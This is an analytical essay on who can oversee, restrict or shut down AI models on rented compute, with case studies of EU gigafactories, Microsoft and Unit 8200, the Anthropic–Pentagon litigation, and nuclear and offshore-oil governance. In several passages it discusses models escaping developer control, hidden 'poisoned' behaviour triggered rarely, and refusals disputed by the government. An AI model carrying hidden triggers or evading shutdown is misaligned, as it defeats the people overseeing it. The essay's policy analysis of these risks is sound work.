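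The tender requires gigafactories to comply with the EU AI Act, whose safety duties fall mainly on developers. It also lists safety guardrails among the ready-made AI services that a site may offer to public offices and small companies. But its screening and governance rules don't require a developer to show the host its safety tests, and they don't name anyone who must order a dangerous training run to stop. Each January, the host must send EuroHPC JU an audit report and data on the use of the EU's computing time. These reports would help catch a host that overcharged, but if a model escaped its developer's control in February, the escape might not appear in them until the following January, if at all.

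The regulation could even increase the danger, because it supports the release of open frontier models without requiring a safety test first. The Council of the European Union allows EuroHPC JU to give free computing time to European projects that develop these models, and requires the projects to make them widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. Openness lets outsiders study a model and stops one company from controlling it, but developers cannot recall weights once others have copied them. EuroHPC JU could require a safety test when it runs the competition for this time.

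EuroHPC JU could also put safety terms in its contracts with the gigafactories. The regulation requires provisions for "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" to protect the EU's security, which seems broad enough to cover prompt reports of serious incidents and a named official who can order an emergency stop. Companies accept EuroHPC JU's model contract when they submit a bid, and bidding for the large sites closed on 3 December, so new terms for those sites may have to wait for the contracts that fund their expansion. EuroHPC JU still has until February to change the terms for the medium sites.

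## Military customers: Microsoft in Israel and Anthropic in the United States

European governments set the conditions for the gigafactories, and companies can decide whether to bid. When an army rents cloud storage or buys access to an AI model, the supplier usually sets conditions too. The army may not accept them, and it may work in secret on machines the supplier cannot reach. In 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit that had reportedly broken its terms. In 2026 the US defence department excluded Anthropic from its work because the company would not drop two limits on the use of Claude.

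### How Microsoft learned about the phone calls

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian published a joint investigation with the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The reporters alleged that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud for mass surveillance. According to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report*, the unit had collected millions of everyday phone calls in Gaza and the West Bank, stored them in a closed-off part of Azure and analysed the audio with AI.

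Microsoft had already looked into the Israeli military's use of its products and announced in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. On 15 August, Microsoft (2025) opened a new review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. It said its standard terms prohibited the kind of use The Guardian had described.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had worked from the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the ministry's files. The records supported parts of The Guardian's report by showing that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands, as well as AI services.

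A host can therefore learn a good deal from its accounts, its staff's correspondence, and the power and network readings it collects. But a storage bill doesn't show whose calls are in the files or whether they were recorded lawfully. Microsoft needed someone else to tell it what to look for. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments to customers.

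### What Microsoft cut off, and where the data went

On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some storage and AI services. It acted under its own ban on mass surveillance of civilians and did not need a court order. The ministry kept its other Microsoft services. Amnesty International pointed out that these included products for security and military purposes.

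Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings before Microsoft acted, seven weeks after the August article. The Guardian reported that the unit moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Dutch data centre within days of the article. Copying that much data over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take about a week. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud, though neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented.

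The cut-off withdrew Microsoft's help but probably did not end the surveillance. Freezing the storage in August might have kept the recordings in place, but Microsoft would have been holding a government's intelligence files because of a newspaper report. Microsoft could have blocked the AI services sooner with less risk, since that would have slowed the analysis without taking anything from the ministry.

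### "All lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using a version called Claude Gov in March 2025, through other companies' platforms. The terms of use were looser than those for the public and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

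*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the dispute began. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

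Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because using the Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the label implied that it was a danger.

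Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the defence department. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic's main hosts, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all sell to the US military, so his order, read literally, would have made them choose between the military and Anthropic. A government could stop a developer this way without seizing or shutting down any computers itself. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute gave Hegseth the power to impose such a ban on contractors.

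On 2 March Emil Michael, who was leading the talks for the department, signed a memorandum that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. The formal designations followed on 3 March, and the department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The two sides were still negotiating on 4 March, when Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

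### Two designations, two rulings

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What it protects | The department's national security systems | Information technology more broadly |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
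| Ruling in 2026 | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Position in late November | Blocked | In force, with a request for a rehearing pending |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. She held that § 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. Her ruling also covers Trump's order to other federal agencies, but it doesn't require the department to buy Claude.

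The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result under § 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A recent dispute over a military operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. He rejected the free speech claim because he thought the department had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not on its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

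The courts drew different conclusions from some of the same events. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in the operation. Katsas saw this as a reason to doubt the supplier. Lin noted that Anthropic had done nothing to stop the use, and that Amodei had confirmed to the department that he did not object. She gave just as little weight to refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The public health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem.

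The government told the D.C. Circuit that the designations were distinct actions under different laws, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The difference in laws explains part of the split, since § 4713 doesn't require the supplier to be hostile, but it doesn't explain why the judges disagreed about the government's motive.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to its petition as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because it has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,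 2026). The government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

The § 4713 designation applies in the meantime because the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it in April. The department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but contractors may still use Claude for other customers.

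### What Anthropic can do once Claude is on a closed system

The lawsuits produced unusually clear evidence of how much control a developer has over a model that a government runs on closed systems. Most of it comes from sworn statements by two Anthropic executives. Anthropic had an interest in showing that it could not interfere, but the government had strong reason to contradict the executives and offered no evidence that Anthropic could.

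| Can Anthropic… | Anthropic's account | The department's account |
|---|---|---|
| see how the department uses Claude? | No. It cannot read the prompts | No evidence to the contrary |
| change a model already in use? | No. The model is static, and only a new model can replace it | Said in March that Anthropic could alter it during an operation; later dropped this |
| switch it off? | No | Said in March that Anthropic might do so; later dropped this |
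| influence the next model? | Yes, but the department tests each new model and decides whether to use it | Anthropic could hide harmful behaviour in it |

Anthropic hands a finished model to the department or to its main contractor. Cloud companies and the department then test the model on prompts that resemble real tasks, and the department decides whether to deploy it. Anthropic may answer questions and respond to feedback, but it does not run or supervise the tests.

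The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful requests and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's weaker safeguard gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic therefore relied on the customer's promise to respect its two limits. If an analyst used Claude to search through Americans' messages, Anthropic would probably find out from a journalist or a whistleblower, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200. It could then complain, sue or withhold the next model, but the analyst could keep using the current one.

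This helped Anthropic in court, because a company that cannot reach a model can hardly sabotage it during a battle. But it also limits what Anthropic can do about safety problems. If Anthropic discovered that a model already delivered to the department deceived its users in rare circumstances, it could warn the department and offer a replacement, but it could not recall the model. Only the department, or a contractor running the machines for it, could switch the model off.

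Anthropic's remaining control is to train refusals into the model before delivery, and these work on a closed network as well as on an open one. They are imprecise, though, because a model given a batch of phone records may be unable to tell whether the callers are American or whether a judge has approved the search. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning also makes them legally risky, because Katsas counted Claude's built-in restrictions in favour of the designation. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so other suppliers have reason to worry about that part of the ruling.

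By the summer the government had narrowed its case to the danger that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model. Katsas took this seriously at the May hearing, saying that AI would be totally different in three months. The worry has some basis, because tests can miss behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger. But the government conceded in San Francisco that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Any company that replaces Anthropic could also hide something, so the department needs better ways to inspect every supplier's models.

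### Machines and leverage

Microsoft could enforce its terms because it owned the machines. It disabled the subscriptions itself, and Unit 8200 could respond only by taking its data elsewhere. If Unit 8200 had analysed the calls on its own servers, Microsoft would have been nearly as powerless as Anthropic. Microsoft said in May 2025 that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what Israel's defence ministry did on other companies' clouds.

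The US government also had more power over Anthropic than Israel had over Microsoft. Israel was one of Microsoft's many customers, and a foreign one. The US government is Anthropic's customer, but it also regulates the company and can put pressure on its hosts and other customers. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if they stood, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than its defence agreement of up to $200 million. An American host that tried to restrain the US military as Microsoft restrained Unit 8200 would face the same threat, even if it had the technical means to cut off access.

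Both customers could turn to another supplier. Unit 8200 reportedly chose Amazon, and OpenAI announced a deal with the US defence department within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safety measures in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". When one supplier refuses, the government loses time and perhaps some quality, but it can usually find another unless they all refuse together.

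### Who should decide what an army may do?

One argument for leaving military decisions to elected governments is that they are accountable. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a general, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. Another is that officials know things about a threat that a supplier does not. Commanders also need to be sure that a tool will work, and an army that accepted every supplier's rules would have to follow several sets of private rules at once. In a statement published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, the institute's Joel Thayer argues that a company should not enter military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

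Michael said the veto was real. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If so, that was a bad proposal, because the department should not have to call a software company while a missile is in flight. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage limits, and Amodei said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

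Accountability is weaker for the uses that Anthropic and Microsoft refused to support. Voters cannot judge a surveillance programme they don't know about, and Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank do not vote in Israeli elections. In practice, "lawful" means whatever the government's lawyers consider lawful until a court disagrees, and legislators have written few rules for AI in surveillance or war.

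One argument for letting suppliers refuse is conscience. Smith told his staff that Microsoft was not a government and that, like every company, it decides what to offer its customers. Another is that a developer knows better than its customers where its model fails. Anthropic therefore has a stronger case against autonomous weapons, where it was warning about a fault in its own product, than against surveillance, where its objection was largely political and its engineers have no special authority.

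The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government can just not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). They disagree about whether a company may sell to the military with limits attached, and whether the government may do more than refuse to buy if it dislikes those limits.

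Ordinary contract law seems an adequate answer to both. The department had accepted these limits for two years and had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance during that time. When it wanted different terms, it could have switched suppliers with Anthropic's help. Evidence of secret tampering would make a wider exclusion easier to justify, but the government produced none in San Francisco. However, the right to refuse means little if the government can override it under the Defense Production Act, and no judge has considered Hegseth's threat to do so.

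Even an agreed limit on a closed system does little if nobody checks that it is followed. Claude Gov already records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see. An inspector with a security clearance, who reported to Congress and not to the commanders using the model, could read the scores and investigate the worst of them without giving Anthropic any say over operations. Anthropic could also warn the inspector about a dangerous fault, and the inspector would need the authority to order the model shut down.

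## Jointly owned nuclear plants and uranium enrichment

Anthropic and the US defence department went to court partly because no law said who may limit a model or switch it off. American nuclear plants have clearer rules, even when several companies own one, because federal law separates owning a reactor from running it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each owner to possess its share and normally licenses a single company to operate the plant. That company answers to the NRC for safety, however small its share.

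### Seven owners, one operator

Palo Verde, a nuclear plant west of Phoenix, has three reactors and seven owners. The NRC licensed all seven "to possess" the plant but only Arizona Public Service (APS) "to use and operate" it.

| Owner | Share of Unit 3 | May operate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona Public Service | 29.1% | Yes |
| Salt River Project | 17.49% | No |
| Southern California Edison | 15.8% | No |
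| El Paso Electric | 15.8% | No |
| Public Service Company of New Mexico | 10.2% | No |
| Southern California Public Power Authority | 5.91% | No |
| Los Angeles Department of Water and Power | 5.7% | No |

No owner has half the votes. NRC's *In the Matter of Arizona Public Service Company; El Paso Electric Company* (2026) explains that APS makes all technical decisions except those that need every owner's approval. The order doesn't list the exceptions, but joint owners usually want a say over large capital projects. A co-owner could therefore try to influence safety through the budget, for instance by refusing to pay for a new pump. APS would still have to meet the conditions of its licence, and would have to shut the reactor down if it couldn't. The co-owner would then lose its share of the electricity, so it has a good reason to pay for the pump.

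Joint ownership also spreads the cost of a shutdown. A reactor producing 1,300 megawatts earns about $1.2 million a day if electricity sells for $40 a megawatt-hour. APS would lose only about $360,000 of that, and the other owners would bear the rest without being able to overrule APS. This makes it easier for APS to shut down a reactor for safety, but APS also bears less than a third of the cost of its own mistakes.

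The NRC also oversees owners who don't operate the plant. El Paso Electric belongs to an investment fund whose general partner has three individual members. When one of them retired in 2026 and another American replaced him, El Paso Electric had to get the NRC's written consent, which took about 14 weeks, even though nothing changed at the plant. By contrast, buying a share of an ordinary American data centre doesn't require a safety regulator's consent.

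The operator need not own any of the plant. NRC's *In the Matter of Municipal Electric Authority of Georgia* (2014) describes licences for the two newest reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, that let Southern Nuclear build and operate the reactors and let the owners possess but not operate them. Georgia Power, which has the same parent company as Southern Nuclear, owns 45.7 per cent. Oglethorpe Power owns 30 per cent, a group of municipal utilities 22.7 per cent and the city of Dalton 1.6 per cent, according to NEI's *Vogtle Co-Owners Vote to Continue AP1000 Construction Project*.

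These owners voted in 2018 on whether to keep building, and in 2022 Oglethorpe and the municipal group sued Georgia Power over who should pay for cost overruns. Georgia Power later agreed to pay Oglethorpe $413 million, according to Nuclear News' *Georgia Power to pay Vogtle co-owner for project cost overruns*. The dispute gave neither plaintiff any right to run the control room.

### Who can stop a reactor

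The people at the controls must hold individual NRC licences and work for the operating company. A senior operator's licence also allows its holder to direct other licensed operators. If a reading passes a set limit, the reactor's protection system automatically inserts the control rods, which stops the chain reaction within seconds. An operator who thinks the plant is unsafe can also insert them manually. Plant procedures give operators this authority in advance, so they don't have to call seven owners first. Offshore oil rules similarly let workers stop unsafe work.

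Most faults are less dramatic. Each plant's licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment the plant needs in order to run. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *To Be or Not to Be (Shutdown)* explains that they also set how long the reactor may keep running when something on the list is clearly broken. A typical plant has 72 hours to repair a failed emergency generator. If it misses that deadline, it has six more hours to stop the reactor and must then cool it down. The operator and the NRC settled whether the generator matters before the plant opened, so the manager on duty doesn't have to decide.

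Fixed limits can also force a plant to shut down when doing so strains the equipment and brings no safety benefit. The NRC may then agree not to enforce a limit for a while, which is the purpose of its *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants*.

In an emergency, the staff may break the terms of the licence if they must act immediately to protect the public and there is no obvious way to protect people equally well within the rules. For example, if the licence requires a water tank to stay full for one safety system but the reactor core urgently needs that water, the staff may drain the tank. A licensed senior operator, at minimum, must approve this, according to NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*. The rule thus lets someone who is on site even at night, and who knows how the plant works, make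 the decision.

The NRC can also order a reactor to shut down, since every licence is subject to its orders. In March 1987 it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. Three other utilities owned more than half of Peach Bottom, but only Philadelphia Electric had the licence to run it. The three later sued Philadelphia Electric to recover their losses, but they had depended on it and the NRC to notice the problem.

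The NRC does not always use this power. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Nuclear Safety Report 2013* (2019) criticizes the agency for letting Diablo Canyon in California run with weak earthquake protection, even though it ordered six other nuclear sites to shut down until they had fixed similar problems. Lochbaum (2016), in *You Might be Operating an Unsafe Reactor If…*, wrote that the agency had not identified an unsafe reactor in nearly three decades. These are critics of the industry, and the NRC did keep Nebraska's Fort Calhoun reactor closed until its owner had corrected known faults. Refusing a restart is easier than ordering a running plant to stop, because the owners of a closed plant are already without its electricity.

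### EDF's half of five reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 bars the NRC from licensing a reactor to a company that foreigners own, control or dominate. Congress considered a 5 per cent limit on foreign stakes but dropped it, and the NRC set no fixed threshold short of full ownership. Instead, it asked who had the power to direct the plant's affairs, "whether or not exercised".

An early case depended on what that power meant. In the 1960s a German association, partly owned by the West German government, agreed to pay much of the cost of an experimental American reactor. The association would have seats on the project's committees and could send its own staff. A licensing board cancelled the construction permit, but the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, restored it in 1966. According to the NRC's *Commission Case Law, Agency Case Histories, and FOCD Negation Action Plans*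 (2014), the commission cared most about whether a foreigner could "restrict or inhibit compliance" with its security rules and other regulations. The German association could not, and it had no power over the nuclear fuel either.

The largest test came when Électricité de France (EDF), a power company under French government control, agreed to buy 49.99 per cent of Constellation Energy's nuclear business. The business ran five reactors in Maryland and New York. NRC's *Revised Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, from October 2009, describes the measures that kept EDF away from safety decisions:

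- Constellation and EDF each appointed five directors. Constellation's five had to be US citizens, and one of them was always the chairman.
- Ordinary decisions needed support from both sides. If the board was deadlocked over safety, security or reliability, the chairman had the casting vote.
- The chief executive and the chief nuclear officer also had to be US citizens. The chief nuclear officer could order whatever was necessary to protect the public.
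- A committee of outside US citizens advised the company and reported to the government on foreign influence.
- The partners could not make material changes to the rules on safety decisions without the NRC's written consent.

The casting vote covered compliance with an NRC order, putting a plant into a safe condition after an incident, the choice of top executives, and anything else the chairman reasonably considered an urgent safety problem. EDF kept an equal voice on most commercial matters, presumably in return for its investment.

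But Constellation appointed the chairman, so the casting vote protected safety decisions from the French government's influence but not from Constellation's own interest in keeping the reactors running. The NRC relied on its ordinary inspections and licence conditions to guard against that interest.

NRC staff had to review the arrangement again after the deal closed. When the power company Exelon took over Constellation in 2012, they found that EDF could appoint the joint company's finance chief, and that the current one was a French EDF employee. A finance chief doesn't operate the reactors but may have considerable influence over the maintenance budget. Exelon persuaded the staff that the post carried no improper influence over safety, and the staff approved the takeover with a revised plan. In 2014 the NRC let Exelon take over the operating licences directly (NRC, 2014). EDF kept its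 stake and gained an option to sell it, which it used in 2019, according to Exelon Generation (2019).

Foreign control can also build up gradually as foreign companies buy a plant's owners. Maine Yankee, a closed plant that still stored spent fuel, belonged to several New England utilities. British, Spanish and Canadian companies bought some of those utilities one by one, until 74 per cent of the plant was indirectly foreign-owned. The NRC discovered the problem while reviewing a different merger and issued a notice of violation in 2012.

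Enforcement could be slow even when the violation was plain. Autoliv, a Swedish company, bought a small research reactor business in 2000 without asking the NRC. In 2003 the NRC told it to sell. Autoliv couldn't find a way to do so, and the NRC ordered the reactor to stay shut only in 2013.

World Nuclear News' *Ownership issues block Unistar licence* reports that EDF offered to appoint an American chief executive after it became the sole owner of a project to build a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. The licensing board ruled in 2012 that no such plan could make up for 100 per cent foreign ownership.

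### What the ADVANCE Act changed

Today EDF could own that reactor outright. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 lifted the ban on foreign ownership for most American allies, and the NRC's rule implementing it took effect on 7 July 2026. NRC's *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026) lists 37 exempt countries, made up of India and the OECD members other than Turkey, which was under US sanctions when the law passed. The UAE is not exempt, so an Emirati fund would still face the ban on owning reactors, although G42 can now receive advanced chips for sites such as Stargate UAE without an export licence.

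The NRC must still find that a licence would not harm national security or public health and safety. It now has to rely mainly on that judgement. The Breakthrough Institute's *Allowing Foreign Ownership of Nuclear Generation Is a Net Positive*, which supports the change, notes that the NRC has never published a method for making it. The government's committee on foreign investment may also review a purchase, according to K&L Gates' *New Nuclear Regulations Expand Opportunities for Foreign Ownership and Investment* (2026).

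The operator of a French-owned reactor will still need the same licensed staff and be subject to the same NRC orders, which makes it safer to relax the ownership rule. A data centre with no operating licence lacks these other safeguards, so its ownership rules matter more.

### URENCO's centrifuges in New Mexico

URENCO enriches uranium in fast-spinning centrifuges, raising the share of the isotope that reactors use as fuel. The same centrifuges could make material for a bomb. The British and Dutch governments have long owned a third of the company each, and two German utilities have owned the remaining third.

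Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up the arrangement in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. URENCO's managers run the plants and sell enrichment, while a Joint Committee of the three governments oversees security, secrecy, exports of the technology and changes of ownership. The committee decides unanimously, so Germany has a veto even though its government owns no shares. The treaty gives each government a say because the technology is dangerous, whether or not that government receives dividends. The 2005 Treaty of Cardiff added France when a French company bought half of the business that makes the centrifuges.

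URENCO also owns an enrichment plant in Eunice, New Mexico, which opened in 2010. The ban on foreign-owned reactors didn't apply, because Congress had moved enrichment plants to different licensing rules. The three European governments agreed terms with the United States in 1992 that don't give American industry the centrifuge design. The centrifuges come from the European manufacturer as sealed "black boxes", so the Americans who run the plant can use them without learning how to build them. The NRC gets the classified details it needs to license and inspect the plant, and must protect them.

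The NRC can still order the Eunice plant to shut down. A host government can have full authority to stop a machine without having the right to copy it. The same arrangement would suit an AI cluster abroad, where it might be reasonable for the local government to want a way to stop a dangerous model and for the developer to refuse to hand over the weights. Confidential computing could help prevent the host from copying the weights.

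The United States also agreed to use the plant's output only for peaceful purposes, so it looks for other uranium to fuel the reactors that make tritium for its nuclear weapons. This limit on military use is stricter than either of the two that Anthropic asked for. But allied governments negotiated this one, and the United States accepted it in a treaty-like text that a new defence secretary can't cancel in three days.

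The treaties did not prevent URENCO's worst failure. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, copied centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, where they became the basis of the country's uranium bomb programme. Three governments oversaw URENCO, but Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor. An AI developer with a well-guarded head office has the same weakness if a maintenance firm's technician can open the server racks.

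### How far the comparison with AI goes

A single accountable operator is the easiest part of nuclear law to borrow, though it needs adapting. APS controls everything at Palo Verde, from the gate to the fuel. At the planned Ohio campus, SB Energy will control physical access and power, while OpenAI will control the models. A licence could make OpenAI answerable for the whole site, on condition that its contracts let it set SB Energy's security rules and check that staff follow them. SB Energy would still need its own duty to obey a lawful order to stop, in case OpenAI was the source of the problem.

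AI companies could adopt the emergency rule by contract. CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI, for example, does not make clear whether CoreWeave may act if a model attacks its machines. A clause modelled on the nuclear rule would protect a qualified engineer on shift who isolated the machines because people were in immediate danger and no less drastic step would work. OpenAI could reasonably insist on a review soon afterwards.

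Insulating safety decisions from investors would help less, because most of the funds that own data centres do not want to direct a model's safety tests. The pressure not to pause comes mainly from rent and lost sales, and a casting vote would reduce neither. At Palo Verde the owners share the loss from a shutdown, whereas in Ohio OpenAI alone would owe the rent during a pause.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on copying. A reactor exists in one place, so APS can stop it by shutting it down there, but a model shut down at one site may keep running at others. Centrifuge designs are a closer match because they can be stolen, but the designs Khan stole still took years of engineering to turn into working machines. Someone with stolen weights and enough chips could be running the model the same day. Shutting down a reactor is harder in one way than cutting power to a chip, because the fuel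 stays hot and needs cooling long afterwards.

Nuclear operators also have a specialised regulator, the NRC, with inspectors permanently stationed at every operating plant. The United States has no equivalent for AI. The NRC's biggest reorganisation since 1987 is intended partly to improve its "alignment with national priorities", according to Morgan Lewis. A new AI regulator would face similar political pressure with much less experience. It would also lack good measurements. Engineers can calculate how long a reactor may safely run without a spare generator, but nobody can yet say how long a frontier model may safely run after its monitoring fails. The regulator could still require each developer to set a limit in advance, defend it to inspectors and stop running the model when the limit is reached.

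## Jointly owned oil fields and the Deepwater Horizon disaster

The owners of an offshore oil field usually choose one of themselves to run it, through a contract called a joint operating agreement, whereas the owners of a nuclear plant need an operator licensed by the NRC. Mondaq's *This Is Not Another Article About Macondo* explains that even the largest oil companies share fields this way because drilling is so expensive and risky.

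One of these contracts covered the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, which blew out on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people and causing the largest oil spill in American waters. BP operated the well and owned 65 per cent of it. Anadarko, an American oil company, owned 25 per cent, and MOEX, part of the Japanese group Mitsui, owned 10 per cent. Transocean owned the drilling rig, the Deepwater Horizon, and supplied the crew that ran it.

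### What BP's partners could do

The contract, which Anadarko joined through BP's *Ratification and Joinder of Operating Agreement* (2009), gave BP the "exclusive right and duty" to run operations. BP chose the rig and the contractors, and its partners could not direct either. BP could also refuse to carry out work it reasonably believed to be unsafe.

Any operation costing $500,000 or more needed the owners' approval, which they could give in two main ways. A vote needed support from at least two companies that together held half the shares, so BP needed one partner's support despite its 65 per cent. Other decisions went by "election", in which each company chose whether to take part, and the owners of 10 per cent could approve the work. Overruns of more than 10 per cent on a well were decided by election, so if a well with a budget of $100 million was heading past $110 million, BP could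 approve the extra money by itself. A partner that objected could stop contributing, but might lose some of its share of the oil. So even if Anadarko had thought an over-budget well was unsafe, it couldn't have stopped the work by refusing to pay.

In an emergency, BP could spend whatever it thought necessary to remove the immediate threat and tell its partners afterwards. The partners could not stop sharing the costs until the emergency was over, and BP could not resign as operator.

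The partners had much better rights to information. BP had to send them daily drilling reports, test results and copies of government orders. They could see the data live if they had rights to use BP's system and paid the extra cost. They could also visit the rig on 48 hours' notice to observe and inspect, and ask for copies of its safety audits. BP had to notify them of any blowout, death or spill of more than five barrels.

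Removing BP as operator would have been slow. The partners needed cause, such as a final ruling that BP had been grossly negligent, or a serious breach that BP failed to fix within 30 days of written notice. BP had no vote on removal for cause, so Anadarko would have held 71 per cent of the remaining votes and could have made the decision alone. But removal took effect at least 90 days after notice of it, so even after an obvious breach BP would have stayed in charge for about four months.

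The owners shared losses in proportion to their stakes, but a company that caused a loss through gross negligence or wilful misconduct had to bear it alone.

### Who could have stopped work

On 20 April the crew was sealing the well so that the rig could leave. To check the seal, they ran a negative pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether oil or gas leaks in. They misread the result. In its *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana called the misreading a substantial cause of the blowout and estimated that repairing the cement would have cost about $2 million. Anadarko's share would have been $500,000.

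Many people had the authority to stop work on the well. BP could have halted it as operator, and Transocean's installation manager was in charge of the rig while it was connected to the well. BP, Transocean and Halliburton, the contractor that cemented the well, also had programmes that let workers stop unsafe work. But EHS Today's *Deepwater Horizon Joint Investigation Team Concludes BP, Transocean and Halliburton Violated Safety* reports that government investigators found no evidence that the rig crew knew about all the warning signs from the two days before the disaster. Workers who know about only some of the warning signs have less reason to stop a job.

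Cost may also have discouraged people. When a contractor suggested an extra cleaning run for a different task that day, BP's wells team leader complained about the million-dollar cost and asked, "How does this get us to sector leadership?"

Once gas reached the rig, it was unclear who was in command. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) explains that the installation manager was in charge during drilling, and the captain when the rig was moving or in an emergency. A clerical error by the Marshall Islands, where Transocean had registered the rig, had allowed this dual command. After the explosions, the captain asked the installation manager for permission to use the emergency disconnect system, which should have sealed the well and released the rig. He did not know that he could order this himself. A Transocean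 manager said at a hearing that it had "never occurred" to them to ask who was in charge in an emergency (Los Angeles Times' *Chaos described as BP hearings resume* (2010)).

The captain's hesitation may not have changed the outcome. Another crew member had already tried to disconnect the rig, and the signal never left the control panel. The handling of the gas alarms may have mattered more. The crew routinely set some alarms not to sound, so that false alarms wouldn't wake people. When other alarms sounded, nobody on the bridge shut down the engines, though doing so might have prevented or delayed one of the explosions. Transocean had not trained the bridge crew on when to shut them down.

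The contract entitled Anadarko and MOEX to daily reports and possibly live data. Judge Carl Barbier ruled in 2011 that access to information gave Anadarko no duty to intervene, because the contract made BP an independent contractor. On that reasoning, a partner would have had no legal duty to act even if it had seen the bad test result as it came in. Barbier later excluded evidence about Anadarko's knowledge from the trials, and no court established what either company knew.

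### Who paid

The response to the spill cost about $14 billion, and federal law let the government demand all of its clean-up costs from any one of the responsible companies. The Coast Guard billed BP, Anadarko, MOEX and Transocean jointly. BP paid and asked its partners for their shares. Anadarko refused for 18 months, arguing that BP had been grossly negligent, and then settled in October 2011 for $4 billion. In return, BP agreed to cover future compensation claims against Anadarko, though not penalties. MOEX had settled in May 2011 for about $1.07 billion.

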